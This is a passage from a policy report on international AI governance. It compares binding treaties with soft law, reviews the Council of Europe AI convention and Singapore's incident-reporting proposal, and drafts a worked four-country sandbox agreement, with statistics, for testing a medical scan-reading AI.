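The historical evidence partly fits. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%, so complying was easy. World trade rules became much stricter in the 1990s, and so did their enforcement. Under the old rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members had authorised sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), members authorise retaliation unless they all object.

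One reply from defenders of the managerial view is that some deep agreements had little enforcement behind them. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the first START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That answer is weak for the missile treaty, which the two countries signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Depth is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can explain away almost any success.

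Enforcement can also fail. The US blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019, and from then on a country that lost a case could stall the case by appealing. This system, which Downs and colleagues cited as proof of the value of enforcement, had depended on a major power's consent. By contrast, most members of the Basel Committee have adopted its standards with no threat of sanctions from it, even though the standards require banks to hold expensive extra capital.

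Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument "fizzles" if states mostly face coordination problems, in which everyone wants the same rule and nobody gains by breaking it. Much of the work in a joint sandbox involves problems of this kind. Once the scan reader's two regulators have agreed on a format for test logs, neither benefits from secretly using another. But they have a reason to cheat when a report would embarrass a company they helped to select. Frontier AI developers and their governments have much stronger reasons, because a country that quietly ignores a limit on training could gain a lead over those that respect it. The managerial school therefore explains most of what happens in a sandbox well, but is a poor guide to an agreement that restrains competition between states.

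### An invented comparison

The value of an agreement could be modeled as its number of members, multiplied by its depth (how demanding it is, from 0 to 10) and by the share of promises they keep. For example, eight countries might sign a demanding treaty and keep most of their promises, while twenty-five might join a voluntary scheme with half the depth and keep half of theirs.

| Agreement | Members | Depth | Compliance | Value |
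|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 8 | 10 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Voluntary scheme | 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 62.5 |
| Voluntary scheme, better kept | 25 | 5 | 0.6 | 75 |

The treaty works better than the voluntary scheme until compliance passes 57.6%, after which the voluntary scheme works better. Nobody could measure compliance with an AI agreement that accurately, so officials could only guess which is better.

Delay weakens the case for the treaty. If the treaty takes three years to come into force and the voluntary scheme takes six months, then after five years the treaty will have produced 72 × 2 = 144 units of value and the voluntary scheme will have produced 62.5 × 4.5 = 281. Even if compliance stayed at 50%, the voluntary scheme would remain ahead for about 19 years.

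The formula treats depth and compliance as separate, although Downs and colleagues argue that they are linked. If the voluntary scheme's commitments were as demanding as the treaty's, its members might keep only a fifth of them, and its value would fall to 25 × 10 × 0.2 = 50. Officials therefore cannot combine a loose scheme's membership with a treaty's content and assume that compliance would stay the same.

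Multiplication also assumes that half the compliance brings half the benefit. This is roughly true when countries share test methods, since each contribution helps. It is false for an agreement to stop a dangerous kind of training, where one country that carries on could endanger all the others. If each of the eight treaty members independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is

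0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If 25 countries each have an independent 60% chance of keeping their commitments, the chance that all of them do is about one in 350,000. The voluntary scheme would be useless for this purpose, even though it was better kept and scored higher in the table.

### When the main AI powers stay out

Counting members gives every country the same weight. Suppose two countries carry out 90% of frontier AI development and the rest of the world 10%. If 25 other countries join the voluntary scheme, they cover at most a tenth of the activity. Putting that share in place of the number of members gives:

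0.10 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now suppose only the two leading countries make an agreement. It is shallower, with a depth of 3, and they keep 60% of their promises:

0.90 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.62

The agreement between two countries is worth more than six times as much as the one among 25. The number of countries backing September's Call for Control is therefore a poor guide to how much frontier development they could restrain.

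The right weights depend on the purpose. For a joint sandbox in medical software, the number of patients or hospitals in the participating countries matters more than where the largest models come from. For incident reports, the number of people who use AI matters, because a hospital in Kenya can discover a dangerous fault in an American model.

### Agreements that bind in part

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. The best-known success is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer, in which countries agreed mainly to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that deplete ozone.

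Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol required countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified it. But its parties later turned modest cuts into a near-complete phase-out. They could do so quickly because a vote can tighten the limits on already listed chemicals for every party without new ratification. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, so its success does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. An AI agreement could use a similar voting rule to update its test methods and still require full ratification for new duties.

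Climate negotiators followed the same route with less success. Their 1992 framework convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but the US never ratified it and Canada withdrew. A framework brings countries into negotiations, but it cannot make the most important ones accept the binding commitments that follow.

The Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto's approach, mainly requires states to follow procedures. Each country must set an emissions target, update it and report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. The Convention on Nuclear Safety likewise requires states to submit reports for review. A treaty of this kind could require AI regulators to publish what they tested and what went wrong, while leaving them free to decide what to allow. Its weakness is that a country can meet its reporting duties while doing very little.

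Voluntary texts can exist alongside treaties. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat the two as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. For example, a voluntary test method might become an annex to a later treaty, or a government that dislikes the treaty might promote a looser text as a reason not to join.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention does not bind anyone yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October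 2026, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it.

The EU took 20 months. Its Parliament first had to consent, and voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force three to four months later. If the remaining four ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

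Those five need not include any major AI power. The EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough. But the EU's single ratification covers a market of 27 countries. A list of signatures or ratifications is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the convention would cover.

Under Article 13 of the convention, each country "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments in which developers can test AI under its authorities' supervision (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Elsewhere the convention uses "shall," so the weaker wording is probably deliberate. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists regulatory sandboxes as one option, along with special guidance and no-action letters, in which a regulator explains when it would not take enforcement action. The drafters left the details to each country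 because legal systems differ so much.

Article 13 is therefore part of a binding treaty but itself has almost no obligation, precision or delegation. It also covers only supervision by a country's own authorities and does not mention joint sandboxes. A minister could cite it to argue for a sandbox at home, but the maker of the scan reader could not use it to demand one.

Other articles of the convention may be more useful for joint tests. Countries must exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", on AI's significant effects on human rights, including effects that arise in research. Two regulators could treat an exit report on biased software as such information. Countries may also make more detailed agreements with each other, provided these do not conflict with the convention. Such an agreement could set up a joint sandbox.

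Each country must report on its implementation within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. But no international court or inspector will check the reports, and countries settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can leave on about three months' notice. An amendment comes into force only when every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could delay a change that all the other parties want. New duties on testing would be easier to add in a separate protocol that binds only the countries that join it.

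### Testing clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements have begun to cover sandboxes too. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. In its article on data innovation, the members recognise that innovation can benefit from "regulatory data sandboxes", in which businesses share data, including personal data, under the applicable national laws. The members "shall endeavour" to work together on data-sharing projects, including these sandboxes.

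The agreement is a treaty with a procedure for settling disputes, but a country would find it very hard to prove that another had failed to endeavour. The clause does not override national laws that forbid sending patient scans across a border, but it gives officials an agreed topic and a reason to ask for a budget. If the scan reader's two regulators were in Singapore and New Zealand, they could start from this clause and write the working rules in a memorandum.

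An older trade rule is closer to mutual acceptance. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as their own. This obligation is binding and backed by a dispute system, but the importing country judges whether the foreign procedure is good enough. A regulator that doubts a foreign test of the scan reader can object that it used different patients or scanners and ask for another test. To remove that discretion, the two countries would have to agree on the test method, as the OECD's members did for chemicals.

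### The case for soft law in a sandbox

Plato-Shinar and Godwin, in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, argue that regulators who run a sandbox together should prefer a detailed memorandum to legislation, because AI changes quickly and a memorandum is easier to adapt. They also worry that a statutory committee would interfere with each regulator's independence and cause friction. Their model is Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox, in which the FCA and the Bank of England let firms try new technology for issuing and trading securities.

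The two authorities' memorandum commits them to consult early when they develop policy, coordinate their requests for information, and tell each other about significant investigations of firms in the sandbox. An advisory panel gives them a regular place to meet. Each authority still makes its own decisions and answers for them. A firm applies through a single entry point.

Nearly all of this could go into an agreement between the scan reader's two regulators. But Plato-Shinar and Godwin write mainly about regulators within one country. The FCA and the Bank of England answer to the same Parliament, apply the same law and can share confidential information under it, and the Treasury could step in if they disagreed. Regulators in two countries have none of these arrangements.

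The British sandbox also relies on hard law. An act of Parliament allows the Treasury to change financial rules for such sandboxes, and the Treasury used that power to set this one up. The memorandum only organises how the two authorities work inside it. The same division would make sense across borders, with each country's law giving its regulator the powers to take part and a memorandum covering the daily work.

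### Singapore's proposal for sharing incident reports

At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports between countries. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that what the world knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures.

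The participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to record. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, and find out what works before considering a wider scheme. The reports would include near misses, which existing reporting duties may not cover. Wong wanted small groups of interested countries from different regions to lead the work, and said the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

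The meeting did not adopt the pilot. In their statement, Norway and Finland announced further expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

Incomplete compliance would do less damage to an agreement on sharing failure reports than to most agreements. Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes a noticeable failure in each country once every two years on average, at random. One country has a 39% chance of seeing a failure within a year. If ten countries share every report, the chance of at least one shared report within a year is 99%. If they share only half their reports, it is 92%. One report does not prove a pattern, but the other nine countries can learn from it what to look for.

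The missing half may not be random, because hospitals and companies have the strongest reasons to hide the failures that make them look careless. Wong compared his idea to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. In the US, pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for an unintended violation that they report promptly. This voluntary system works partly because the regulator has promised to limit punishment. Countries that join Wong's pilot would probably need to make a similar promise, and some might have to change their laws to do so.

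Wong doesn't think voluntary cooperation is enough for everything. Two weeks earlier he had called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten requirements step by step (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). The two proposals complement each other because an auditor has to deal with developers who may have something to hide, while a hospital usually loses little by reporting a fault in someone else's model.

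### Matching the legal form to the function

Officials can go through an agreement promise by promise and ask who would gain by breaking each one. If nobody would gain much, a precise memorandum is enough. If one participant could gain at the others' expense before they noticed or could respond, the promise should be binding and a third party should judge whether states keep it. Whenever a regulator lacks a power it needs, its country's law has to change first.

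| Function | Who might gain by breaking the promise | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange information | A regulator or company with an embarrassing incident | Memorandum, with national laws that protect confidential reports |
| Run tests together | Hardly anyone | Detailed memorandum, plus a national statute if regulators waive rules |
| Accept each other's data | A country that wants to shield its own companies | Memorandum for two regulators; a binding rule for a large group |
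| Review regulators | A government whose regulator is weak | Binding duty to undergo review, with non-binding advice |
| Verify compliance | Any state that is breaking the rules | Treaty with inspectors |
| Order a test to stop | A country whose company is ahead | Binding agreement, with matching powers in each country's law |

Under this rule, a memorandum suits most of what the scan reader's regulators want to do. The main exception is the power to stop a trial in both hospitals at once, because one regulator may resist stopping when its own company has the most to lose. The regulators could make only that part of the agreement binding and keep the rest easy to change.

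## Drafting the agreement: a worked example with four countries

Suppose four countries decide to test the scan reader together. The case and its figures are invented, except for figures attributed to a named source. Country A is home to the company. Country B has a large regulator but no company in the trial. Country C uses the software to screen healthy people, and its law forbids hospitals from sending scans abroad. Country D has older scanners and a regulator with only two AI specialists.

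The regulators put nearly everything into a memorandum of understanding, and only the rule on halting the test has to bind.

### The British template

The four regulators can copy from the *Memorandum of Understanding* for the Digital Securities Sandbox, which the Bank of England and the FCA approved in September 2024. It has 41 paragraphs on seven pages. Under it, the two authorities share relevant information, on request or unprompted, where the law allows. If their staff can't settle a policy conflict, it goes to the FCA's chief executive and a deputy governor of the Bank. In an emergency, either authority may act alone and tell the other as soon as practicable.

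The text can be this short because the underlying law grants the powers. HM Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (Digital Securities Sandbox) Regulations 2023* (2023) obliges the two authorities to adopt and publish a memorandum. It also lets them attach conditions to a firm's approval, order the firm to stop an activity, and suspend or cancel the approval with written reasons.

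The memorandum has no clauses on liability, compensation, shared costs, voting or sending data abroad. Two authorities under one government can manage without these clauses, but regulators in four countries need them. The draft below reuses the British text where possible and adds the missing clauses.

### Scope, eligibility and the lead regulator

> **Clause 1 (scope).** The regulators will test version 3 of the software as an aid to radiologists in one hospital per country, on 750 live scans per hospital. Taking part does not give the company permission to sell the software.

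The regulators could instead sign a general agreement on medical AI and describe each test in an annex. That would take longer now but save time on the next product. Either way, they should describe the test narrowly, or the product's purpose may change halfway through, as Bedrock AI's did.

> Clause 2, eligibility. A company may enter if it has software ready to run on stored scans and a partner hospital in each country where it wants to test. No regulator will add criteria after applications open.

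If each regulator kept its own criteria, as GFIN's members did, a company could meet three regulators' criteria and fail the fourth's for reasons unrelated to its product.

> Clause 3, lead regulator. B's regulator is the company's single contact, keeps the timetable and circulates reports. It cannot decide for the others.

B's regulator is a safer choice to lead than A's. A's regulator already supervises the company, but A also has the most to gain from a good result. A can still enforce its own law against the company if B leads. Rotating the lead would spread the work but lose knowledge at each handover. With no lead, the company would answer the same questions four times.

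### Data and confidential information

> **Clause 4: Data transfer.** Scans stay in the hospital that took them. Each hospital sends the lead regulator its counts and a test log without patients' names. Each national regulator checks a random sample of the log against hospital records.

A central database would make the analysis easier, but C's law does not allow one. The error limits below can be calculated from the counts alone.

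> **Clause 5. Confidentiality.** Before entering the experiment, the company agrees in writing that the four regulators may share with one another any information it gives one of them. A regulator that receives information from another consults the regulator that supplied it before passing it to anyone else or using it in court.

The duty to consult comes from the British memorandum, though there it applies only "where practicable". The draft adds the company's consent because the British text leaves each authority to work out what it may disclose, and a cautious official in one of the four countries might hold back an incident report while the lawyers decide. The company cannot consent for patients, so each regulator has to name the national law that lets it share hospital records. The regulators could rely on such laws for everything, but that would take longer.

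### Liability and compensation

> Clause 6, liability and compensation. The company insures the trial for €5 million before live use begins. If the software contributes to a patient's injury, the insurer pays compensation within 60 days without proof of fault. The patient may still sue.

Without this clause, an injured patient in D might have to sue a company in A and prove which of several parties was careless. A government guarantee would also pay patients quickly, but taxpayers would bear the company's risk. The clause leaves open how the company and the hospital split the final bill, and the insurer can pursue that afterwards. A memorandum also cannot protect the regulators from lawsuits if national law does not.

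### Versions and incidents

> Clause 7, change of version. Radiologists use one version throughout, and the hospital records its hash with every result. The company may run a newer version on the same scans if it does not show radiologists the output.

The regulators could approve a plan for updates in advance, as device regulators do for products on sale. But in a short trial, updates would leave too few scans to assess any one version.

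Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, give a reason not to combine the versions. They tested the same models on chest X-rays from two American institutions and one Spanish one. Two of the models, tested on identical images, shared only about a third of the significant differences in error rates, so one model's failures were a poor guide to the other's. Two versions of one product are probably more alike than these two models, but that still has to be tested.

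> **Clause 8 (Incident reporting)** A hospital reports every serious error and near miss to its regulator within 24 hours of discovering it. All four regulators receive the report within 48 hours. No regulator penalises a hospital for an honest mistake that it reports on time.

A serious error here is one in which the software's output led a radiologist to write a wrong report that could have changed or delayed treatment. If the radiologist catches the software's mistake, it is a near miss. Reporting only injuries would reduce paperwork but lose most of the early warnings.

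Hospitals must also look equally hard for errors, because one that looks harder will find more and seem more dangerous. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A second radiologist in each country therefore rereads every scan within a week, and the hospitals follow the patients for three months.

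### Stopping the test

> Clause 9, suspension. Any regulator may halt the test in its own country at once. If two do so, the company stops it in all four. A regulator that has not halted the test must give the others its reasons within two days. Restarting requires three votes and the consent of the regulator in each country where the test restarts.

Suppose that, over the whole trial, each regulator has a 10% chance of calling a halt over a false alarm and an 80% chance of calling one over a real danger that affects every country. If they judge independently, the rules compare as follows:

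| Regulators needed to stop the whole test | Stops for a false alarm | Stops for a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 99.8% |
| Two | 5% | 97% |
| Three | 0.4% | 82% |
| Four | 0.01% | 41% |

Requiring two regulators to call a stop prevents most needless stoppages with little loss of safety. In practice, the regulators would read the same reports and tend to agree, so these differences would be smaller. The rule is weakest when only one country can see the danger, so the others must give their reasons if they continue.

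Each regulator can bind the company to the clause by writing it into the approval, so that the company may use the software on patients only while fewer than two regulators have called a halt. Some countries may not let a regulator tie its decisions to those of foreign authorities. Those countries would need a short binding agreement and probably a new law. Even where the condition is lawful, a regulator could later remove it under pressure from its own government, and a treaty would make that harder.

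### Exit and publication

> **Clause 10 (Exit).** Live use ends after 750 scans in each country or at the end of month 10, whichever comes first. Three regulators may extend the timetable once, by up to three months. The hospital then removes the software, and radiologists finish all open cases without it.

A company might prefer to keep its software running while it applies for a licence. That would avoid disrupting the hospital, but the trial could become an approval that nobody had granted, much as Canada's crypto platforms stayed in their sandbox longer than intended. The British sandbox also has a fixed end, because its regulations lapse on 8 January 2029. Firms there must also plan their exit before they start, and the Bank of England's *Gate 2* guidance describes how the Bank reviews their wind-down plans.

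> **Clause 11 (Publication)** The lead regulator publishes one exit report, which shows each country's counts beside the total and includes any regulator's dissent. The company may ask the lead regulator to remove trade secrets, but not counts. Each regulator gives the others 24 hours' notice before making a public statement about the test.

The 24-hour rule comes from the British memorandum, where it covers announcements about enforcement. The company agrees when it enters that the results will be published, so it cannot withhold a bad one later.

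A researcher who also works at Brazil's data protection authority told a 2025 workshop on sandboxes that sometimes the company writes the exit report and sometimes the regulator does (Digital Watch, *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*, 2025). A regulator is the better author here, because foreign authorities will rely on the report. Four national reports would be easier to agree on but harder to compare.

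### Costs, votes and disputes

> **Clause 12: Cost sharing.** Each country pays for its own regulator and for the extra scan reading and follow-up. A, B and C each pay 30% of the shared costs and D pays 10%. The countries pay B for its work as lead from the shared budget.

If the shared costs are €600,000, D pays €60,000 and the others pay €180,000 each. Equal shares of €150,000 would be simpler but might deter D from joining. B could receive €120,000 for its case officers, since a regulator that leads without pay may not volunteer again. The company still funds its own work. It could also pay the regulators a fee, but they might then come to depend on the firms they test. A speaker at the same workshop suggested dividing costs among the sectors affected, so the €60,000 from D might be split between its health ministry and data protection authority.

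> **Clause 13. Votes.** Each regulator has one vote, however much it pays. The test goes ahead in each country whose regulator approves the testing plan, provided at least two regulators approve it. The regulators can change the common method with three votes, and a regulator that disagrees may withdraw.

If each regulator independently had a 70% chance of supporting a change, all four would support it 24% of the time and at least three would do so 65% of the time. Unanimity would protect a regulator from being outvoted, but so does the right to leave. Votes weighted by payment would let A, B and C ignore D.

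Under clause 14, staff have five working days to settle a disagreement. If they can't, the heads of the regulators have another ten. If it is still unsettled, three outside experts publish an opinion, which the regulators may reject but must explain why.

Under the British memorandum, unresolved conflicts go to senior officials of two authorities that answer to the same Parliament. No single body oversees all four regulators, so a disagreement between them could otherwise last until the trial ended. Binding arbitration would produce a decision, but perhaps not within 14 months. Each regulator can halt the test at home without waiting for the experts.

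With these clauses, the draft covers the main matters that authorities should settle under the EU's December Recommendation, except intellectual property and a plan for reaching the market. It also adds terms on costs.

### A timetable of 14 months

| Months | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Regulators confirm their legal powers, sign the agreement and arrange loans of staff | Each can name the law that lets it share reports and halt the test |
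| 3–4 | The company and the regulators write the testing plan | At least two regulators approve it |
| 5–6 | Hospitals run the software on stored scans, including 100 confirmed tumours in each country | Good enough results in that country, insurance and a wind-down plan |
| 7–10 | Live use on 750 scans per country | No halt in force |
| 11–13 | Follow-up of patients, checks of logs, analysis | Three months' follow-up for the last patient |
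| 14 | Exit report | |

The British sandbox also works in stages, with firms first testing, then doing live business under limits, and then growing, according to the FCA's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)* page. Firms that pass the first gate still cannot do live business, according to the Bank of England's *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard*.

Fourteen months is ambitious. The TRADE's *HSBC approved for Bank of England’s digital sandbox* reported that HSBC was the first applicant cleared to go live in that sandbox, in July 2026, nearly two years after the memorandum. A securities depository is much more complicated than one diagnostic tool, but the British authorities were working under a single legal system. The four countries can keep to their timetable only if, before month 1, the text is largely agreed and the company has secured its hospitals.

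### What 750 scans can show

Suppose no hospital finds a serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For one country's 750 scans it gives 3 ÷ 750 = 0.4%, and for all 3,000 scans it gives 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%. If there is one serious error, the same reasoning gives about 4.7 ÷ n.

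| Scans | Upper limit with no serious error | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 375 (one country, halfway) | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 750 (one country) | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 (all four) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A minister in D might be tempted to announce that the error rate there is below 0.1%, but this would follow only if the rate were the same in all four countries. If the rates differ, the chance of no error anywhere is about

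exp[−750 × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)]

Setting this equal to 0.05 limits the sum of the four rates to 0.4%. Their average is then at most 0.1%, but a single country could account for the entire 0.4%. D therefore learns no more about its own patients from the three thousand clean scans than from its own 750, unless it has reason to think its patients resemble those in the other countries.

For example, suppose the rate of serious errors is 0.3% in D and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.075%, so the pooled claim is true, but patients in D face three times the advertised limit. The trial would have about a one in ten chance of finding no serious errors.

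Differences in AI performance between hospitals are common. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed version of a chest X-ray program at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The program found 77% of the visible nodules and masses overall, but from 58% to 83% at individual hospitals. One hospital had only eight patients with visible nodules or masses, so chance explains some of the gap, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

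Pooling can even reverse a ranking. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) tested ways to detect when software has outlined an organ wrongly. One method looked better on the pooled scans but worse within each site, because it had partly learned to tell the sites apart. The paper recommends reporting both pooled and within-site results, as clause 11 does.

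The number of scans can also mislead, because only a patient who has a tumour can be harmed by a missed one. If 1% of the people screened in C have a tumour, its 750 scans include about eight. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 31% for eight tumours. A perfect record in C would be compatible with a serious error in almost a third of its tumour patients. The paper warns against inferring from so little data that a treatment is harmless, which is why the stored scans include 100 confirmed tumours. Those scans measure how often the software misses a tumour, but not how often it would mislead a radiologist.

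### A serious error in one country

At the end of month 8, when each hospital is halfway through its test, the second radiologist in D finds a tumour that the software did not mark, on a scan that the first radiologist had reported as clear. The hospital recalls the patient and tells D's regulator the next day. The regulator halts the test in D, and all four regulators have the report within 48 hours of the discovery.

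The hash shows that the hospital was running the agreed version. B asks the other hospitals to search their logs for scans from the same model of scanner. C finds two near misses on an identical machine and halts too, so the company has to stop everywhere, including in A, whose regulator wanted to continue. The insurer compensates the patient if the delay caused harm.

One error in 375 scans is a rate of 0.27%, with an upper limit of 1.3%. That is too little evidence to call the software safe or dangerous, so the regulators look for the cause instead. The company discovers that the software reads images from that scanner badly. A, B and C vote to restart without the scanner. D's hospital has no other scanner, so the trial there ends, and the exit report must limit its conclusions to newer equipment.

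If C had found nothing, the test would have continued in three countries while D investigated, which is a drawback of not letting one regulator stop it in all four.

### A model update halfway

Suppose instead that nothing has gone wrong by the end of month 8, and the company wants to replace version 3 with version 4, which it says finds more tumours. If the hospitals switched, each country would finish with 375 scans on each version. Even if neither version made a serious error, the country could rule out only a serious error rate above 0.8% for each, twice the planned limit. Combining the two sets of scans would assume that the versions make the same mistakes.

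Under clause 7, radiologists keep using version 3 while version 4 runs silently beside it. By month 10, the regulators have 750 live scans on version 3 and a direct comparison of the two versions on 375 scans per country. But silent running cannot show whether radiologists would rely too heavily on version 4, so the exit report covers version 3 only.

If version 4 repairs a dangerous fault, the hospitals should stop using version 3. The regulators halt the test, rerun the stored scans with version 4 and restart the live count from zero. At the planned pace, 750 new scans take four months, longer than the extension allows. The regulators would have to accept fewer scans and a weaker conclusion, or agree on a new test.

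### A country with two specialists

D's regulator could simply observe, which would require little of it but produce no results for its own patients. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reports that AI tools detected a median of 95.2% of cases in eight studies from high-income countries and 88% in seven from poorer ones. The difference may come from the clinical setting rather than the software, but either way D can't safely assume that A's results apply to its own patients.

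D therefore takes part with the help of a statistician on loan from B, who works with D's two specialists, and the four regulators share the analysis software. A would be a poor choice of lender because its staff might be reluctant to find fault with a company from their own country. D's own specialists check 60 log entries against hospital records, which takes ten hours at ten minutes per entry. D keeps its vote and its power to halt, since the borrowed statistician only advises.

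Before signing, D needs to check that it has the legal authority to run a sandbox. The head of an African forum on sandboxes says regulators' authority to do so is often unclear, Digital Watch reports.

In later tests, D could specialise in testing medical AI on old equipment, which many hospitals still use. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, suggests that regulators with uneven resources build centres of excellence in particular fields and share them. It also warns that specialised sandboxes can end up favouring national interests, so D's results would need the same checks as the other countries' results.

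### If the subject were a frontier model

The clauses on publication, costs and disputes would need only modest changes. Most of the others would need new terms.

| Clause | Scan reader | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One medical use | Dangerous capabilities, including in models that the company uses only internally |
| Eligibility | Any company with partner hospitals | A handful of developers, which must consent or face a legal duty |
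| Lead regulator | One with no company in the trial | One with secure facilities and legal power over the developer |
| Data transfer | Scans stay in the hospital | The model stays with the developer, and evaluators go to it |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets and patients' records | Also details that would help an attacker |
| Liability | Insurance for known patients | Possible harm to people in any country, perhaps beyond any insurer's means |
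| Change of version | One version throughout | New tests after further training, or when the model gets new tools or more computing power |
| Incident reporting | Within 48 hours | Within hours, and to countries outside the test |
| Suspension | Two regulators stop the test | A binding power to stop use or further training |

The statistics would also change. The rule of three assumes that the tested cases resemble those the product will handle later. Scans from the same hospital roughly fit that assumption, but people who want to misuse a chatbot search for the requests that get past its safeguards. Three thousand harmless answers are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could obtain. Even without attackers, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in every million requests.

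The halting clause would be the hardest to adapt. D can protect its patients by switching the scan reader off in one hospital. But if D stopped testing a frontier model, the developer could carry on training it in A, and people in D could still come to harm. Two votes would not stop the training unless A had already agreed to obey them, and by agreeing, A would give up control over one of its leading companies.
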